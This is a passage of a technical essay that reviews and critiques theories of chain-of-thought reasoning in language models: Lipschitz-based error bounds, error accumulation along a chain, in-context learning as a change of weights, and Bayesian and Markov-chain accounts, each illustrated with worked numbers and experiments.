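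These updates change the prompt but not the weights. In the addition experiment, fine-tuning changed the weights, which then stayed fixed during the test. Tong and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they didn't measure how far any one step moved the model's prediction. Bachmann and colleagues' potential, the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point in a chain, would measure that.

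The formula applies to anything a language model writes, including a row of dots or a false proof, so it can't explain why one chain helps and another doesn't. Tong and colleagues explain this with two theorems, one that bounds the error of a single prediction and one that bounds the error of a whole chain.

### The error of one step

Tong and colleagues compare the pretrained model M with an ideal model M* that always does the task as intended. They treat the outputs of both as numbers and define the error on a prompt z as

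ℓ(z) = |M(z) − M*(z)|.

The goal is to bound the error on a new prompt using the errors on prompts like those in pretraining. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so we can treat every prompt as a point in space and measure the distance between two prompts. The Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which the error can change along the line from a pretraining prompt to the new one. If L is small or the distance is short, the error can't grow much between the two prompts.

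Tong and colleagues link a large L to ambiguous demonstrations. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, the rule could be to name the capital or the largest city, so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. A small change to the prompt could switch the model's answer from one to the other. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out the capital as the rule.

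The researchers tested this idea by asking two Qwen models to name the sport that goes with a country. The larger model got 60% right when given eight demonstrations that paired countries with distinctive national sports, and 20% when the eight demonstrations fitted several possible rules. With two demonstrations, it got 42% and 27%. Clear demonstrations also helped in a similar test with companies and people, but the gap didn't widen as the researchers added more. The tests show that clear demonstrations matter, but they don't measure L.

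The theorem itself has a problem. In the short version in the main text, the error on a new prompt is at most the largest error on any pretraining prompt multiplied by a factor that grows with L. If the model makes no errors on pretraining prompts, this limit is zero, so the model would make no errors on any new prompt either, however strange. That can't be right. The full version in the appendix has a second term that the short version leaves out:

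ℓ(z) ≤ Aⁿ × e + (1 + Aⁿ) × s / (2√n).

Here e is the largest error on pretraining prompts, s is L times the distance, and n is any positive whole number. A is 4 divided by the share of the line that pretraining prompts cover, so it is at least 4. Tong and colleagues choose n so that they can replace the second term with (1 + Aⁿ)/2. This replacement is at least 2.5 even for a model with no pretraining errors, so the limit is uninformative if the worst possible error is 1.

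The second term comes from the method of proof, which replaces the error along the line with a polynomial and has to allow for the mismatch. The definition of L gives a tighter limit without any polynomials:

ℓ(z) ≤ e + s.

For example, if e is 0.01, L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.2, then s is 0.1 and the simple limit is 0.11. The longer formula gives 0.29 at best, and 2.54 with the replacement that Tong and colleagues make.

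Under the simple limit, a model's error on a step stays small if its error is small on similar pretraining prompts and the new prompt is either close to those prompts or separated from them by a range where the error changes slowly. So a model can learn a step well and still fail at it in an unfamiliar prompt.

### How errors build up

For a whole chain, Tong and colleagues imagine the ideal model writing its own chain from the same starting prompt. Let Δ(k) be the distance between the two prompts after k steps. It starts at zero and grows when the model writes something different from the ideal step. They assume that

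Δ(k+1) ≤ β × ℓ(z^(k)) + α × Δ(k).

The first term is the new error, and β is how far that error moves the prompt. The second term is the old difference, and α is how much it grows during the step.

Suppose β is 1 and the model makes an error of 0.01 at each of three steps. If α is 1, the errors add up to 0.03. If α is 2, the limit is 0.01 after the first step, 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03 after the second, and 0.01 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.07 after the third. The table also shows what happens when one step is bad.

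| Errors at the three steps | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.50, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 2.03 |
| 0.01, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

One bad step accounts for nearly all of the limit on the error. When α is above 1, a bad step matters most at the start of the chain, because every later step enlarges its error. The value of α matters more in longer chains. If each of twenty steps has an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.2 when α is 1 and more than 10,000 when α is 2.

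Both cases occur in arithmetic. If a partial sum is off by 10, it is still off by 10 after the model adds 3, so α is 1. But the grounded chain for seven-digit addition also multiplies a six-digit sum by 10, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10.

The recursion doesn't account for a model recovering from its errors. Because f only adds text, a wrong line stays in the prompt, and Δ never shrinks under any ordinary measure of distance. But on easy problems, Gemma 2 9B usually recovered from the errors that Jia and Mu inserted into its chains. The true error of a model that corrects itself can therefore be far below the limit.

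### Many easy steps

The running-sum task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* is a good test of this recursion because each step only adds a number to the total. If the total is 1 too high and the model adds the next value correctly, the new total is also 1 too high, so α is 1.

If the nearly perfect accuracy on the first step means an error rate of 1%, and that rate stays the same on every turn, then at most 15% of runs would contain an error after fifteen turns, whether or not the errors are independent. More than half of Qwen3-32B's runs contained one, so an average of more than 3.3% of runs had their first error on each turn.

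No mistakes came before those first errors, so the error rate must have risen as the record grew longer, even though every answer in the record was correct. Mistakes then lowered accuracy further.

Both effects belong in the new-error term, ℓ(z^(k)), which depends on the whole prompt at that point in the chain, including its length and any mistakes in it.

Training Qwen3 to reason at length removed the effect of earlier mistakes on later steps, so a theory of chain-of-thought also has to account for how training can change a model's response to its own errors.

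### An error on the wrong side

The theorem about whole chains combines the recursion with the limit for single steps. The formal version in the appendix is

ℓ(z^(K−1)) ≤ R + L* × (the accumulated earlier errors),

where K is the number of steps and L* is the fastest rate at which the ideal model's last output can change with its prompt. R is the difference between the model's final answer and the ideal chain's final answer:

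R = |M(z^(K−1)) − M*(z*^(K−1))|,

where z*^(K−1) is the ideal chain's last prompt.

The theorem bounds only the error of the last step, on the left-hand side, which compares what the two models would write from the same prompt. It should bound R, the error that matters to anyone using the model, but R appears on the right-hand side as part of the bound.

Suppose the ideal chain ends in 10. Because of earlier mistakes, a perfect last step from the model's own prompt would give 13, but the model writes 14. The last step is off by 1, the earlier mistakes account for 3, and the final answer is off by 4. The theorem then amounts to 1 ≤ 4 + 3, which is true but puts no upper limit on the final error.

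The proof uses the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The same inequality also gives 4 ≤ 1 + 3, or in general

R ≤ ℓ(z^(K−1)) + L* × Δ(K−1).

This is a usable limit, because everything on the right comes from the errors of individual steps. Adding the simple limit for each step gives

final error ≤ Σₖ wₖ × (eₖ + sₖ),

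where wₖ is how much an error at step k has grown by the end of the chain. The informal version of the theorem in the main text has no R and adds up the errors of all K steps, so it has the same general form as this corrected limit. The repair therefore saves the qualitative conclusion that a chain is accurate if the model makes small errors at every step and later steps don't enlarge them too much.

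### What the theorems assume

The proofs depend on several assumptions about prompts and the lines between them:

- The error must change at a limited rate along the straight line from a pretraining prompt to the new prompt. Almost every point on that line corresponds to no text at all. Halfway between 7 + 8 and 7 × 8, for example, is a symbol that nobody can type.
- Pretraining prompts must cover some length of the line. But Tong and colleagues draw their prompts from a finite set of texts, and a finite number of points has no length. The assumption can hold only if each prompt stands for a whole region around it. The simple limit, e + s, doesn't need this assumption.
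- All prompts must have the same length. Tong and colleagues fill shorter ones with padding tokens, and they show that this changes the model's internal calculations little if the padding receives little attention.
- The ideal model's output must change at a limited rate as its prompt changes.

The recursion for Δ is also an assumption. One can nearly always find suitable values of α and β for a particular pair of chains after the fact, so their size is what matters. Tong and colleagues did not estimate α, β or L for either chain in the addition experiment. The chain with the practised steps did better, which agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test the formula.

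### Why "only" does not follow

An upper limit on a chain's error can't show that the chain fails. A limit of 0.03 guarantees that the error is small, but with a limit of 2.03 the error could still be zero. An unlearned step raises the limit and so removes the guarantee, but this doesn't show that the chain can't help.

To prove that a chain with an unlearned step never helps, Tong and colleagues would need a lower limit on its error that is at least as high as the error of direct answering, but they have no lower limits. The evidence that chain-of-thought helps only when the model has already learned each step therefore comes entirely from the addition experiment.

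The theorems don't quite establish the other half of the claim either, because comparing upper limits on two methods' errors doesn't show which method is better. If the limit is 0.5 for direct answering and 0.2 for a chain, the true errors could still be 0.1 and 0.15, and the chain would do harm. Prystawski and colleagues avoided this problem in their theorem by calculating the bias of both methods exactly, though only for a very simple case.

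### A chain as a change of weights

The word "update" has another meaning in research on in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as a particular change to its weights.

A transformer consists of blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer gathers information from the rest of the prompt, and a small network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output without the extra text and a′ its output with the text. The model computes Wa′. It would get the same result without the text if its weights were W + ΔW, where

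ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Suppose W, a and a′ are single numbers instead of matrices, with W = 3, a = 2 and a′ = 4. With the extra text, the model computes 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 3, and (3 + 3) × 2 is also 12. In real models, ΔW has rank 1, like a LoRA correction with r = 1. But the stored weights don't change, and the same text corresponds to a different ΔW for each token the model processes.

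The result is exact, but it holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained model. Useful and misleading steps both correspond to a change of weights, so the result doesn't predict whether an unlearned step will help. Dherin and colleagues also show that, with a simplified form of attention and carefully chosen weights, the change matches one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, on the examples in the prompt. A model could in principle learn something new from its demonstrations this way, but this special case doesn't show that large language models do.

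Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the prompt and every block of a more realistic transformer. They note that their analysis covers generating only one token, whereas a chain contains many. Researchers could apply the formula again after each token, but they would still need a separate theory of which changes bring the model closer to the answer.

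### Working out the task

Bayesian theories start from the idea that a model has learned many tasks in pretraining and uses the demonstrations to work out which one it faces. In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the model's answer as an average over possible tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

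P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | prompt).

For example, GPT-3.5 received two demonstrations that paired the US with 2 and France with 66, followed by a question about Japan. It answered 100. When the demonstrations also gave the countries' dialling codes, 1 and 33, it recalled that Japan's is 81 and correctly answered 162. GPT-3.5 could already recall the codes and double them, and the written steps showed it that this was the task.

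Hu and colleagues split the error into two parts. The prompting error comes from uncertainty about the task. Its upper bound shrinks in proportion to e^(−λn), where n is the number of demonstrations and λ measures how clearly the right task differs from the others. The pretraining error comes from what the model learned imperfectly, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

In their analysis, a task's rarity in pretraining matters surprisingly little. The upper bound on the prompting error is proportional to 1/√π, where π is the task's share of pretraining. If that share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the bound becomes ten times as large. With λ at 0.5, about five extra demonstrations make up for this increase. But the theorem doesn't cover tasks that never occurred in pretraining.

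They also prove that, if pretraining was perfect, chains do at least as well as direct answering on average, because the steps provide extra information about the task. The average runs over all tasks and prompts, so a particular chain can still do worse than direct answering. They illustrate this with sums in which cities stand for their longitudes, so Paris plus Beijing is 2 + 116 = 118. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on 200 such questions with ten demonstrations.

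| Steps in the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Both longitudes | 81.5 |
| First city's longitude only | 70.5 |
| Facts about the cities' populations | 2.5 |
| Population facts and the first longitude | 66 |
| Population facts and both longitudes | 80 |

Every prompt asked GPT-4 to explain its steps briefly, so the row with no steps isn't a true baseline of direct answering. For example, in one failure after demonstrations without steps, GPT-4 subtracted time zones. The comparison is therefore between steps GPT-4 chose and steps it copied from the demonstrations.

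In the case of the population facts, GPT-4 could presumably recall populations and ages well enough, yet its accuracy fell almost to zero. For Sydney minus New York, it listed facts about both cities and answered −2 instead of 225. Being able to do the written steps wasn't enough, because learned steps also have to make the rest of the task easier, and these left the real problem unsolved and pointed to the wrong one.

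The most successful chain also had a weak step. According to Hu and colleagues, all of its errors came from rounding, such as when GPT-4 rounded Moscow's longitude of 37.6 to 37. If errors are independent and equally likely for both cities, an accuracy of 81.5% means GPT-4 got each longitude right about 90% of the time.

Hu and colleagues assume that each pretraining document contains several complete chains for the same task. A model trained this way has seen whole chains as well as separate steps, so the theory doesn't explain how a model combines steps it has never seen together. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* makes this objection to an earlier version of Hu and colleagues' work and assumes instead that pretraining teaches single steps. The demonstrations then show which steps to use and in what order.

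In that theory, demonstrations that include steps make it easier to rule out the wrong procedure. With m demonstrations, part of the upper bound on the error shrinks like x^m for direct answering and x^(mK) for a chain, where x is below 1 and K reflects how many steps distinguish the right procedure from its rivals. With x = 0.5, four demonstrations and K = 3, this part is about 0.06 for direct answering and 0.0002 for a chain.

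The limit also includes a penalty for the difference between the task and pretraining, and *Beyond the Prompt* increases this penalty when the steps look different from those in pretraining. This addition fits the claim about learned steps well. However, the theorem divides the penalty by the probability of the whole prompt, which is tiny for any long text. A prompt of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Even a very small difference from pretraining then makes the limit far greater than 1, but the limit applies to a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The theory describes a plausible mechanism, but we can't use its formula to work out how unfamiliar a step has to be before a chain fails.

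### Learning the steps from the prompt

The Markov-chain theory of Wang and colleagues treats an unlearned step in almost the opposite way. Their idealised model has no prior information about the steps and learns them only by counting outcomes in the demonstrations, so it can learn any step with enough examples.

The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely outcome and the next most likely. In one of the paper's examples, the first step leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.8, and the second step leaves the state unchanged with a probability of 0.7. The final result is state 1 in 62% of cases and state 2 in 38%, a gap of 0.24, while the smallest gap for a single step is 0.4. Leaving other factors aside, a chain therefore needs only about 36% as many examples as would be needed if they showed only the results.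 With other probabilities from the paper, the smallest gap is 0.28 for the whole task and 0.2 for a single step, so a chain needs about twice as many.

A chain of thought can therefore do worse than direct answering even when the model has initially learned equally little about both. The theory guarantees a large benefit only when all the steps follow the same rule.

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a language model invented rules such as "add 1 with a probability of 0.8, otherwise subtract 2". Chains of thought helped more when both steps used the same rule. The model was also asked questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state. Chains of thought helped more on these when both rankings used population, or both used area, than when the question mixed the two.

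These tests support the point about shared rules, but they don't show a model learning a new computation. Any capable model can already add 1 and subtract 2, and it must have learned the sizes of cities in pretraining. The demonstrations taught it which familiar operation to use, and the Bayesian theories also explain this.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* takes a position between these theories by splitting the expected error of reasoning into the benefit of replacing a hard problem with easier ones and the error that accumulates across steps. An unlearned step increases the accumulated error, but the chain still helps if the benefit is larger. This matches the comparison p^K > d and doesn't need a fixed threshold for "well-learned".

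### What more demonstrations should do

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict when a prompt includes more and more demonstrations of a chain with an unlearned step.

| Theory | Expected effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Distance from pretraining prompts | Depends on whether they make the step clearer |
| Change of weights | No particular prediction |
| Bayesian choice among learned tasks | The model becomes surer of the task but no better at the step |
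| Markov chain learned from the prompt | The model learns the step, and accuracy rises |

In the addition experiment, the accuracy of the ungrounded chain fell as the number of demonstrations rose from zero to five. This is evidence against the Markov-chain prediction, at least for so few examples. The drop fits the Bayesian theories if the demonstrations shifted the model toward a procedure it couldn't carry out and away from a direct method that sometimes worked. But the drop could also have occurred because the model copied an awkward format, as GPT-3.5 did in Singh and Strouse's tests.

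Both kinds of theory can explain Codex's success on long additions, because the prompt combined a new layout with familiar operations. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to measure accuracy on the unlearned step itself as they add demonstrations. The Markov-chain theory predicts that this accuracy will rise towards 100%, while the Bayesian theories predict that it will level off at a level set by pretraining.
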